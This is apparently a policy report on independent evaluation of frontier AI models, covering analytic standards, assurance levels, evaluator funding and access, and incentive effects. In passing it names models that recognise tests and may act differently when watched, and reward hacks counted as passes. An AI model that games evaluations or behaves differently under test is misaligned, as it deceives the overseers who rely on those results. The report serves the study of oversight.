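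The standard on **visuals** dates from 2014, when President Obama was already receiving his intelligence briefings on an iPad. Evaluators can apply it directly, for example by charting scores at several token budgets, with error bars, to show at a glance whether performance was still rising when the test stopped.

### Who decides whether a report is independent

The directive requires political independence, but a written rule does not guarantee compliance. In February 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe ordered 19 intelligence products retracted or substantially revised (Lyngaas, 2026, *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*). The president's advisory board had identified them while reviewing hundreds of products from the previous decade, and an internal CIA review agreed that they fell short on tradecraft and independence.

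The CIA released three of the products, whose subjects included women in violent white extremism and contraception during the pandemic. The former officer writing in The Contrarian read all three and found that they made clear judgements, cited reporting and gave no policy advice. He thinks analysts could learn from the retractions which conclusions are acceptable. Outsiders can't settle the dispute about the other 16 because they remain secret. Later in 2026, two former officials and one current official told reporters that some analysts were avoiding assessments that conflicted with White House views for fear of retaliation, according to The Straits Times' *‘Little lily pads’*.

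Both sides of this dispute appeal to the same standard. Evaluators could face the same problem if a developer, or a government with a stake in the result, could have a report withdrawn for "bias". Whoever applies an independence rule therefore needs to be independent of both the report's subject and its readers.

### How an evaluator's position differs

An intelligence analyst mostly works with evidence that other people collected. Evaluators produce their own by experiment, so they can repeat a test or change one condition to find out what caused a result, which an analyst studying a coup cannot do. But if the same team designs the test, runs it and interprets the results, it may carry a mistaken assumption through every step. An analyst who receives a doubtful report from a collector has the advantage of not having produced it.

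A developer typically gives permission for an evaluation of its model and comments on the draft report, which the subject of an intelligence report doesn't usually do. The developer is also the evaluation report's first user. ODNI requires intelligence analysts to base their work on all available sources and to address critical gaps. Because the developer largely decides which sources are available to an evaluator, the evaluator can meet this requirement only by listing what it asked for and didn't get.

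Foreign governments also hide things, so the directive tells analysts to consider possible denial and deception when they describe their sources. Evaluation awareness creates a similar problem that is harder to solve. An analyst who distrusts an agent can look for satellite images or intercepted messages, but an evaluator who suspects that a model recognises tests may have only test results to work with. The best alternative evidence is usually the record of how the model behaves in ordinary use, which the developer holds.

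A negative result is also weaker than it looks. Suppose a model fails a task on every one of n independent attempts. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that the failures leave plausible at the usual 95% level:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 10 failures, p is 26%, so the model might still succeed about one time in four. The evaluator would need 59 failures in a row to bring p below 5%, the top of the directive's band for "almost no chance". Even then, p applies only to that task, harness and budget. If the token budget is too small, as in the earlier example of The Last Ones, a capable model could fail all 59 attempts.

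### When a result expires

An evaluation result applies to one configuration, which is the model and everything around it, including the developer's standing instructions, input and output filters, tools, memory, and the rules that send some requests to a different model. Brundage and colleagues use "configuration drift" for changes to these parts that leave an earlier result out of date. If a developer kept the same weights but connected a new tool or relaxed a filter, the product's risks would change.

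A result also may not cover other models the developer was running at the time, such as research models, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A favourable report on the flagship model can be correct and still mislead a reader who treats it as a report on the company.

Some results last longer than others. If an evaluator shows that a model can write a working exploit, that remains true of those weights. A finding that the model can't do so may stop holding even if the developer changes nothing, because someone may build a better harness. Findings about safeguards go out of date most easily, since a developer can replace a filter in an afternoon.

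Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of checks to how quickly the subject of each check changes. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen. Automated monitoring would track the API's behaviour continuously. They also propose retiring findings when conditions change, and information security and aviation already have similar rules. In aviation, an organisation has to seek an amendment to its approval if its activities change so that it no longer meets the requirements.

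Financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error must be before it counts, but AI evaluators have no consensus on how much a model's abilities must change before someone should test it again. Evaluators will waste time on trivial updates if the threshold is too low, and customers will rely on results that no longer describe the product if it is too high.

Australia's intelligence service has a review that evaluators could adapt. According to CENTRA Technology, the service's analysts check whether their key judgements still hold after a year, then defend their conclusions to a senior manager. The review takes time away from new work, and it can lead analysts to think that only the key judgements matter. A year would also be far too long for AI, because a model that was at the frontier when evaluators wrote their report could no longer meet Brundage and colleagues' definition of frontier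 AI by then.

### Audit opinions, scientific papers and safety cases

A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against agreed accounting rules. Under *AS 1000*, the current US standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), auditors must obtain reasonable assurance about whether the accounts are free of material misstatement (error or fraud important enough to affect an investor's decision), and then give an opinion. The PCAOB's earlier *AS 1001* explained that reasonable assurance isn't absolute, because of the nature of audit evidence and of fraud. Accountants can also do a lighter review that gives limited assurance, reporting only that they saw nothing to suggest a material problem. An AI evaluation that finds nothing wrong usually resembles this lighter review, though readers may treat it as a full audit.

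Financial auditors know this misunderstanding as the expectation gap. IAASB's *Fraud and Going Concern in an Audit of Financial Statements*, a discussion paper from the international standard-setter, contrasts public perceptions of the auditor's role with the auditor's actual responsibilities. FRAS Canada (2021), a Canadian standards organisation, described the gap as growing. An accountants' association, ACCA, divides it into three parts, which also occur in AI evaluation:

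| Part of the gap | In auditing | A likely equivalent in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | The public misunderstands what auditors do | A customer thinks that "externally tested" means someone certified the model as safe |
| Performance gap | Auditors don't do what the standards require | An evaluator doesn't read the transcripts |
| Evolution gap | The public wants something that audits don't yet provide | A regulator wants proof that a model behaves the same when nobody is testing it |

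People disagree about who is at fault for the audit expectation gap. CAQ (2021), which represents the US audit profession, argues that the knowledge gap is most often responsible, a view that suits auditors because it places the fault with the public. ICAEW's *The audit expectation gap* (2021) reports that one of the 84 responses to the discussion paper, from the investor adviser PIRC, attacked the paper's premise and called for its withdrawal. The public isn't simply mistaken about fraud, because auditors already have a duty to consider it, as *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, from the US securities regulator, the SEC, makes clear. Evaluators likewise shouldn't assume that every disappointed reader misunderstood the job, especially if the report's summary claimed more than the tests could show.

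In peer review, a journal editor asks other specialists to judge a paper's methods and reasoning, and they often demand changes before publication. They seldom repeat the experiments, so peer review is better at catching weak arguments than false data. It can also take months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. Most papers address general questions, such as how a type of model learns, while an evaluation report supports a decision about a particular product. Evaluators could still ask an outside specialist to comment on the draft alongside the developer, since the specialist would have less stake in the findings.

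A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe, and engineers use them in industries where failures can kill people. It differs from an evaluation report mainly in the burden of proof. The company has to show why the system is safe enough, and a gap in the evidence counts against it. Evaluators usually look for dangers instead, and readers may be reassured if they find none. An evaluation can supply evidence for one step of a safety case, for example that a model can't carry out a certain attack, but the developer also has to explain what happens if that step fails. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, in which METR accepted the conclusion but disputed parts of the argument, was close to a review of a safety case.

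### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state how much confidence readers can place in the conclusions. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which includes the access of the levels below it:

| Level | Typical work | What a reader can conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months on one system, through an API, with some non-public information | The auditor found no glaring problems in that system | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; practices that differ from the documents; anything the company hid |
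| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months, with gray-box access, internal documents and staff interviews | In the areas examined, direct evidence supports the company's claims | Problems in areas not examined; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with white-box access and authority to examine anything | The conclusion is very likely true, and most concealment would have come to light | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
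| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by independent teams, including hardware checks and surprise inspections | The conclusion holds even if the company tried hard to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor could say that it had reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. At AAL-3, it could add that the company had disclosed all its large training runs. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 for the highest-stakes uses, such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

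An assurance level describes confidence in a conclusion, favorable or not. An auditor could have very high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. Assurance levels matter most for reassuring conclusions, though, because even limited access can be enough to reveal a danger.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out evaluations,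 so they stand to benefit from demand for audits, though they are frank about what the lower levels would miss.

By these definitions, many current evaluations fall below the bottom level. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, well short of a few weeks. Embedded evaluators can have much deeper access, but access alone doesn't determine the level. AAL-3, for example, requires funding from someone other than the audited company, so Accenture's work at Anthropic couldn't qualify while Anthropic pays for it.

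The expectation gap could also apply to the assurance levels. Auditors at AAL-2 still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, but a customer who reads only the label "moderate assurance" might not realise this. Reports should therefore state the level and, right beside it, what an audit at that level can't detect.

### Where the comparisons break down

An audit opinion is useful because readers know which accounting rules the auditor applied. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria, which is the strongest objection to comparing evaluations with audits. An evaluator can check whether a developer followed its own safety policy, but a company with a lax policy will pass more easily. Two developers could therefore receive equally favourable reports at the same assurance level while taking very different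 risks.

Standards can develop gradually, as they did in auditing. According to the Federal Register (2024), the PCAOB adopted the accounting profession's own general standards on an interim basis in 2003, and AS 1000 replaced them more than 20 years later. AI evaluators could also start with imperfect criteria, but accounting already had a long history by 2003, and what auditors examine changes far less from year to year than AI models do.

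Evaluators also have few chances to learn whether their judgements were right. An analyst who judges that a government will probably fall within a year can check a year later. But nobody will run the real test of an evaluator's judgement that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. If the developer adds safeguards because of the warning, the absence of an attack doesn't show that the evaluator was wrong. Some narrower predictions can be checked quickly, such as whether outsiders will find a universal jailbreak within a month of launch, but the results reveal little about how well the evaluator judges catastrophic risks.

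Rapid changes in AI models make this worse. An auditor who has examined a company's accounts for five years knows where mistakes tend to occur, but an evaluator who knows last year's model just as well may still miss what is new in the next one. An evaluator's past accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about its next report than an auditor's would be.

These objections count heavily against giving AI models a simple verdict like an audit opinion, but much less against most of Directive 203. An evaluator can describe its sources, state its uncertainty and consider alternatives without a pass mark or a long record. Even good standards can become routine, though. At the 2020 conference, Jim Marchio of the National Intelligence University reported a fear that intermittent emphasis on the standards had turned them into a box-checking exercise. An evaluator could treat them the same way by adding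 an "Alternatives" paragraph to every report and filling it with explanations that nobody on the team had taken seriously.

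## How do pay and access affect what evaluators report?

An evaluator can follow good analytic standards and still have a reason to soften its conclusions. The most familiar reason is the auditee-pays model, in which the organisation being evaluated chooses and pays the evaluator. Financial auditors and bond-rating agencies work this way, as does Accenture at Anthropic. Developers can also influence evaluators in several other ways, most of which can affect even evaluators that take no money from them.

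### The channels of influence

The hope of repeat work often gives evaluators a stronger incentive to report favourably than the more visible fee for a single job. If Anthropic pays Accenture the same amount whatever Accenture finds, the fee gives Accenture no direct reason to write a kinder report, but the hope of being hired again does. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, argues that evaluators who depend on continuous demand from AI companies may produce favourable assessments to keep those customers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the same worry to CNBC (2026), saying that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?"

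Evaluators who work for free also need the developer's permission to return. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind California's two new laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators feel they must be careful if they want to be invited back. Her account is secondhand and her sources are unnamed, but they had little to gain from admitting this.

An evaluator may sell the developer something besides evaluations. Apollo Research, for example, promotes a product called Watcher on the same website as its research. Readers of its reports should ask whether the developer being tested is, or might become, a Watcher customer.

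Equity and future jobs affect individual evaluators more than their organisations. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that some evaluators used to work for AI companies and may still hold shares that they can't yet sell. Others may later want a job at a company they have evaluated. The owners of an evaluation firm can have a similar interest if a developer might buy it.

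Friendships can also influence evaluators. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

None of these channels requires anyone to lie. In the earlier example, an evaluator could defend a score of 30%, 34% or 41% for the same 50 tasks. An evaluator who wants to please the developer can choose whichever score looks best for the developer and may sincerely believe it is right. The developer can also get a mild report without pressuring anyone, by hiring the evaluator whose usual methods find the fewest problems.

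### What candour costs

An invented example shows how these incentives work. Suppose an evaluator expects future work from a developer to be worth $2 million. It has a 90% chance of keeping that work if it writes a mild report and a 60% chance if it writes a critical one. If V is the value of the future work, m the chance of keeping it after a mild report and c the chance after a critical one, then:

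cost of candour = V × (m − c) = $2 million × (0.9 − 0.6) = $0.6 million

Now suppose that someone exposes a softened report 5% of the time. If q is the chance of exposure and L is what the evaluator would then lose, softening the report is worthwhile financially unless:

q × L > V × (m − c)

With these figures, L has to exceed $0.6 million ÷ 0.05, or $12 million. That would be a very large loss for most AI evaluators. METR, one of the best funded, received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. A small start-up may not have $12 million to lose, so a larger penalty would make no difference to it. If it could lose at most $5 million, the chance of exposure would have to be above 12%.

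Each reform changes a different part of the calculation:

| Change | Cost of candour | Loss needed to deter softening |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.6 million | $12 million |
| The evaluator refuses fees but still values future access at $1.5 million | $0.45 million | $9 million |
| A cap limits future work from this developer to $0.5 million | $0.15 million | $3 million |
| Someone else picks the evaluator, so a critical report lowers its chance of future work only to 85% | $0.1 million | $2 million |
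| Outside checks raise the chance of exposure to 20% | $0.6 million | $3 million |
| The cap, the independent choice and the outside checks together | $25,000 | $125,000 |

Stronger penalties, such as the loss of a licence, would increase L directly. Cooling-off periods, during which an evaluator's staff can't take a job at a company they have examined, would reduce a gain that the example leaves out.

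The calculation covers only money. Many people become evaluators because they worry about AI, and they might willingly give up $0.6 million to publish a warning. A developer may also prefer a critical report, either because it wants to fix problems before launch or because nobody would believe an evaluator that never finds any. In that case, c could be as high as m, and the evaluator would lose no money by being candid. The formula also applies to the opposite bias. If an evaluator's donors are more likely to give again after an alarming report, the evaluator loses money by writing a reassuring one.

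### Evidence from other fields

The best evidence on paid examiners comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants over two years, randomly assigning about half to a new system and leaving the rest to hire and pay their own auditors.

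Under the new system, plants no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements to check them. In the second year, the researchers also tied part of the auditors' pay to accuracy (see the next section).

Under the old system, auditors who worked for the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. In response, the plants reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

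The trial tested a package of changes, so we can't tell from it how much each one contributed. Random assignment reduces the auditor's hope of repeat work, and repeated measurements increase the chance of exposure. In the invented example, either change alone would cut the loss needed to deter softening by at least three quarters, but nobody knows whether either would have been enough on its own in Gujarat.

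*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. It compares the ratings that Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) gave the same set of nearly 800 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's was already charging the companies that issued bonds, while S&P charged investors until 1974 and then switched to charging issuers.

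S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's when investors paid for them. After S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred among bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where S&P had most to gain from pleasing the issuer. Because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a general change in the economy is unlikely to explain the result. But the change in who paid S&P was not randomly assigned, and the comparison doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, since S&P may have been too strict before 1974.

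The best-known example of an auditor with a side business is Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services, including consulting. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and thought its fees could reach $100 million a year. Koivula and Tlaie conclude that Andersen looked the other way to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

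Enron is a single case that people remember because it ended in disaster, so it can't show how often consulting fees corrupt audits. It does show that a severe penalty may fail to deter. Andersen had annual revenue of more than $8 billion and stopped auditing public companies within a year of Enron's collapse. Even a 1% chance of losing one year's revenue would have been an expected loss of $80 million, more than Enron paid it in 2000. So the firm had good financial reasons to be strict. But Enron mattered far more to the partners who handled the account than to the rest of the firm, and they may have thought exposure was very unlikely.

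### What carries over to AI

In Gujarat, technicians could return to a chimney, measure the same pollutant again and compare it with a legal limit. AI evaluators have no agreed limit and often no way to repeat a test. They also have more freedom to choose tasks and decide how to count results. A softened evaluation would therefore be harder to expose than a false pollution reading, which strengthens the incentive to soften it.

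Other differences favour AI evaluators. There are only a few dozen of them, and their leading reports attract wide attention and are read closely by specialists. A pollution auditor in Gujarat that lost its reputation could probably still find plants that wanted a cheap certificate, but METR's donors would have little reason to keep funding it if nobody trusted it.

The bond study suggests looking for bias in the reports where the evaluator has the most to gain. In AI, those would be reports on the largest developers, which can offer the most work and the most valuable access, and reports on models whose results are close to a threshold that would delay a launch. An evaluator has less to gain by softening a report on a model that is clearly safe or clearly dangerous.

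No published study appears to have measured whether payment or dependence on access biases AI evaluators. Thurnherr and colleagues make a reasoned argument, and Bauer-Kahan's remark is second-hand testimony. Comparing paid with unpaid evaluators wouldn't be enough, because evaluators test different models by different methods and, as Staufer and colleagues found, tend not to disclose who paid. A convincing study would have several evaluators test the same model and would randomly assign payment or the promise of future access. Because there are so few evaluators, such a study could probably detect only a large bias.

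Some anecdotal evidence suggests that developers don't always punish criticism. METR disputed parts of Anthropic's argument about sabotage in 2025, and Anthropic gave it much deeper access a year later. METR and Redwood Research showed how serious the Hugging Face incident was, and OpenAI agreed to further assessments by METR within three months. But both companies were under intense public pressure by then, and dropping the best-known evaluator would have looked bad. They might treat a less prominent evaluator differently, or treat METR differently once public interest fades.

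### Who funds the evaluators

METR depends on donations. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, more than five times its total contributions for 2024. Its website lists foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute among its supporters. METR also earns a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses what it calls significant free tokens from developers for evaluations, research and engineering.

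METR also took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face incident, which removed one possible source of bias, but the investigation was still limited by time. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three researchers spent six days on site over three visits and had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

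Donations also have to cover high salaries. METR's founder, posting on a forum as elizabethbarnes, wrote that METR has to compete with the leading developers for people who understand the latest safety research. The people best able to evaluate a developer are often the people it would like to hire, which makes conflicts of interest over future jobs harder to prevent.

Vals AI, a for-profit company, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026, according to CNBC. Its investors will expect a return, so its incentives depend on who buys its services. A bank choosing between models wants an accurate ranking, while a developer wants its own models ranked highly.

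Transluce accepts no payment for its current work at OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Anthropic pays Accenture directly and defends this as necessary because the work is urgent. It wrote on its blog that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI use public money, so they don't lose a customer by publishing a critical report. They still rely on developers for early access. CAISI's agreements with developers, for example, are voluntary. The institutes also answer to politicians, who may want a national champion to look safe or a foreign competitor to look weak.

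### Access as a form of payment

Employee-level access may be worth more to an evaluator than a fee, because only the model's developer can grant it. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

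UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that METR is the only evaluator at the top of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those at the lowest level, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. An evaluator that hopes to move up a level has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if nobody at Anthropic intends this.

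Gyges had objected a month earlier that Anthropic could revoke METR's access whenever it liked. The October arrangement answers part of this objection, because Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's conclusions. But Anthropic granted the access voluntarily, and no law obliges it to continue. Embedding could also strengthen the social ties that worry Gyges. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues. This should help METR find problems, but METR's staff may become less willing to criticise people they work with every day.

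OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the nonprofit's access does not meet that description. Transluce's staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, a selection of OpenAI's internal evaluations and a large number of transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for further access.

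Transluce and OpenAI also plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details. OpenAI will therefore be deciding how much access to give Transluce next time while Transluce writes its first report. This is the same situation as in the invented example, but without the fee. To reduce the problem, Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Readers can then at least see whether OpenAI gave less access after a critical report.

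Control over access can also distort a report, which the formula doesn't account for. If the developer chooses which training runs, documents and employees the evaluators see, even honest evaluators may miss the worst problems. OpenAI selects the employees that Apollo's team can talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, the team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, criticised these restrictions because employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also noted that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

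OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. OpenAI has some reason for caution, since an employee might reveal a trade secret in an informal chat. But the restrictions also let the company learn who wants to talk to the evaluators, which could discourage the employees with the most to tell them.

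Mother Jones argues that an assessment can't be truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each of them. Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI, so the magazine has an interest too. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and considers all four assessors good choices, but agrees that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise.

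Goodfire's role is the least like an outside evaluation. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the work looks a lot like contracting. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners value their independence, but a possible sale of that size would matter far more to them than any evaluation fee.

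### The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to help them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni said he had also worked on OpenAI's response to the incident.

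Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He said that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

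Balesni said OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, but that she had previously needed the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove her access afterwards, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

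OpenAI rejects their account. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company's research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They also said that there had been a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had described, and that the company does not fire people for raising concerns. OpenAI told KJZZ that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. METR declined to comment.

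The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI hasn't published its investigation, and it has legitimate reasons to keep employment matters private. The researchers have given specific accounts under their own names, but they can't disprove allegations that OpenAI hasn't made public. Both sides could be partly right if the rules on talking to evaluators were unclear. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the three wrote to OpenAI asking it to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody has to guess. He sides with the researchers but accepts that OpenAI may have good reasons it can't share.

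The dismissals could affect evaluations whichever account of them is true. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Employees who can't tell which conversations are allowed will probably say less to evaluators. Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to withdraw from METR. That hasn't happened, since METR is one of the four assessors in the November programme, but much of their concern remains because the programme restricts talking to employees.

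### Remedies

Independent assignment combined with outside checks is the best-supported remedy, because the Gujarat trial tested both. Support for the other remedies comes mainly from argument and other industries' experience.

**A pooled industry fund** would collect money from developers, then choose and pay the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution of roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading developer by their estimate. An independent nonprofit would run the fund. A developer could no longer drop an evaluator for writing a critical report, but developers could still jointly cut the fund's budget or try to influence its board. The fund would also be the main customer for many evaluators, who might then avoid offending it. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to help set it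 up, which would give the developers' industry body influence from the start.

**Assignment by a regulator** removes more of the developer's choice of evaluator. It also makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one, which Brundage and colleagues want to prevent through standardised terms of engagement. Fathom proposes that government license independent verification organisations, and its proposal is also part of a bill in Congress. Fathom's Andrew Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that rely on developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". But under licensing alone, a developer could still choose the most lenient licensed organisation.

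The best objection to having governments assign evaluators is that an official might send a weak evaluator to a favoured company, or not know which team has the right skills. Matching skills is harder here than in Gujarat, where all the plants needed similar measurements, because a biology team can't replace a cybersecurity team. Thurnherr and colleagues also cite a review of nine auditing regimes which found that heavy involvement by public bodies can make evaluations less efficient. A regulator could address the skills problem by choosing at random among a few evaluators qualified for the particular test.

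**Payment by insurers** would make the evaluator's client a company that loses money if the report is too favourable. An insurer that covers a developer wants to know about the risks, so a critical report could make it more likely to hire the evaluator again. But an insurer cares only about losses it has to pay for. Its policy may exclude the worst ones, and a catastrophe could cost more than all its assets. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI's systemic and global risks make insurance difficult, and think it would work only alongside robust liability laws. An insurer competing for a big developer's business might also accept a lenient evaluation to win the contract.

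Philanthropy already works as a way to fund METR. It removes the need for fees without new legislation, and it lets an evaluator choose its own questions. But donors can change their minds, and Koivula and Tlaie consider donations too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Donors who are worried about AI may also prefer evaluators who share their views. METR reduces this risk by having many supporters, but it still needs access from developers, which donors can't provide.

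**Revenue caps** would limit the share of an evaluator's income that comes from one developer. They are hard to apply in a market with so few customers. An evaluator whose only clients were five developers paying equal amounts would get 20% of its income from each, so it couldn't meet a 15% cap without finding other work. A cap would also have to apply to offices or teams as well as to the whole firm. Enron provided about 0.6% of Andersen's revenue, well below any likely limit, but it was extremely important to the partners who worked on the account.

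**Cooling-off periods** limit how soon evaluators can take jobs at the developers they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues want them in both directions, so that a developer's former employees also can't immediately evaluate it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cool-off periods and conflict disclosures among its protocols. The main objection is that evaluators are already short of experts. Someone who has just left a developer knows where its problems are likely to be, and a year later much of that knowledge may be out of date. People may also refuse to join an evaluator if it means giving up their best-paid career option. An evaluator could instead let a developer's recent employees advise on where to look, while people without ties to the company write the conclusions.

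Koivula and Tlaie also suggest rotating evaluators who work with a single company, as Britain requires for listed companies' auditors. Rotation makes repeat work less valuable to an evaluator, but each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning. Giving several evaluators access at the same time avoids this problem. More than 200 researchers and evaluators recommended it in their open letter, according to Jefferson Public Radio, and asked that each group get the same access as the company's own safety employees. An evaluator is more likely to be caught softening a report if two others are examining the same model. But all three may still want the developer to invite them back, so at least one should have funding and access that the developer can't withdraw.

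## What happens when evaluators are rated on their performance?

Performance ratings, like pay and access, can affect what evaluators write. The rating may come from an inspector who issues a formal grade, a manager who awards bonuses, or a customer deciding whom to hire next. Few AI evaluators receive formal grades yet, so most of the evidence is about intelligence analysts and financial auditors.

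### What a rating can measure

| Measure | What it encourages | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Testing more models and finishing more reports | Whether anyone read the transcripts |
| Speed | Delivering before the launch | Abilities that only a longer test would reveal |
| Compliance with procedure | Consistent methods and full records | A badly chosen test, carried out correctly |
| Users' satisfaction | Clear and relevant reports | Errors that users can't see |
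| Errors found by inspectors | Careful, well-documented work | Mistakes that leave no trace in the files |
| Accuracy against outcomes | Correct conclusions | Claims that nobody can check for years |

An evaluator's output and speed are the easiest things to measure, but they are the least informative about quality. People who use evaluation reports care most about accuracy, which is the hardest to measure in AI evaluation.

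### Why a partial rating can make work worse

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991. In their model, an employee divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the employer pays a bonus for a measurable task, the employee puts more effort into it and less into the others. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity, which the tests don't measure.

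Suppose an evaluator has 40 hours before a launch. Running one set of tasks takes 4 hours and reading its transcripts takes another 6, so the evaluator can finish 4 sets if they read every transcript and 10 if they read none. If each completed set earns a bonus, an evaluator who reads the transcripts earns six fewer bonuses. In the earlier 50-task example, 6 of the 20 passes were reward hacks, and an evaluator who skipped the transcripts would have reported all six as successes.

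Paying for transcript reading as well wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a manager can count the transcripts someone opens but can't measure how carefully they read them. Holmström and Milgrom's model suggests two better remedies. If the unmeasured task is essential, a flat salary can work better than a bonus, even if the employer can measure the other task perfectly. The employer can also split the work, so that engineers earn bonuses for completed runs and salaried reviewers read the transcripts.

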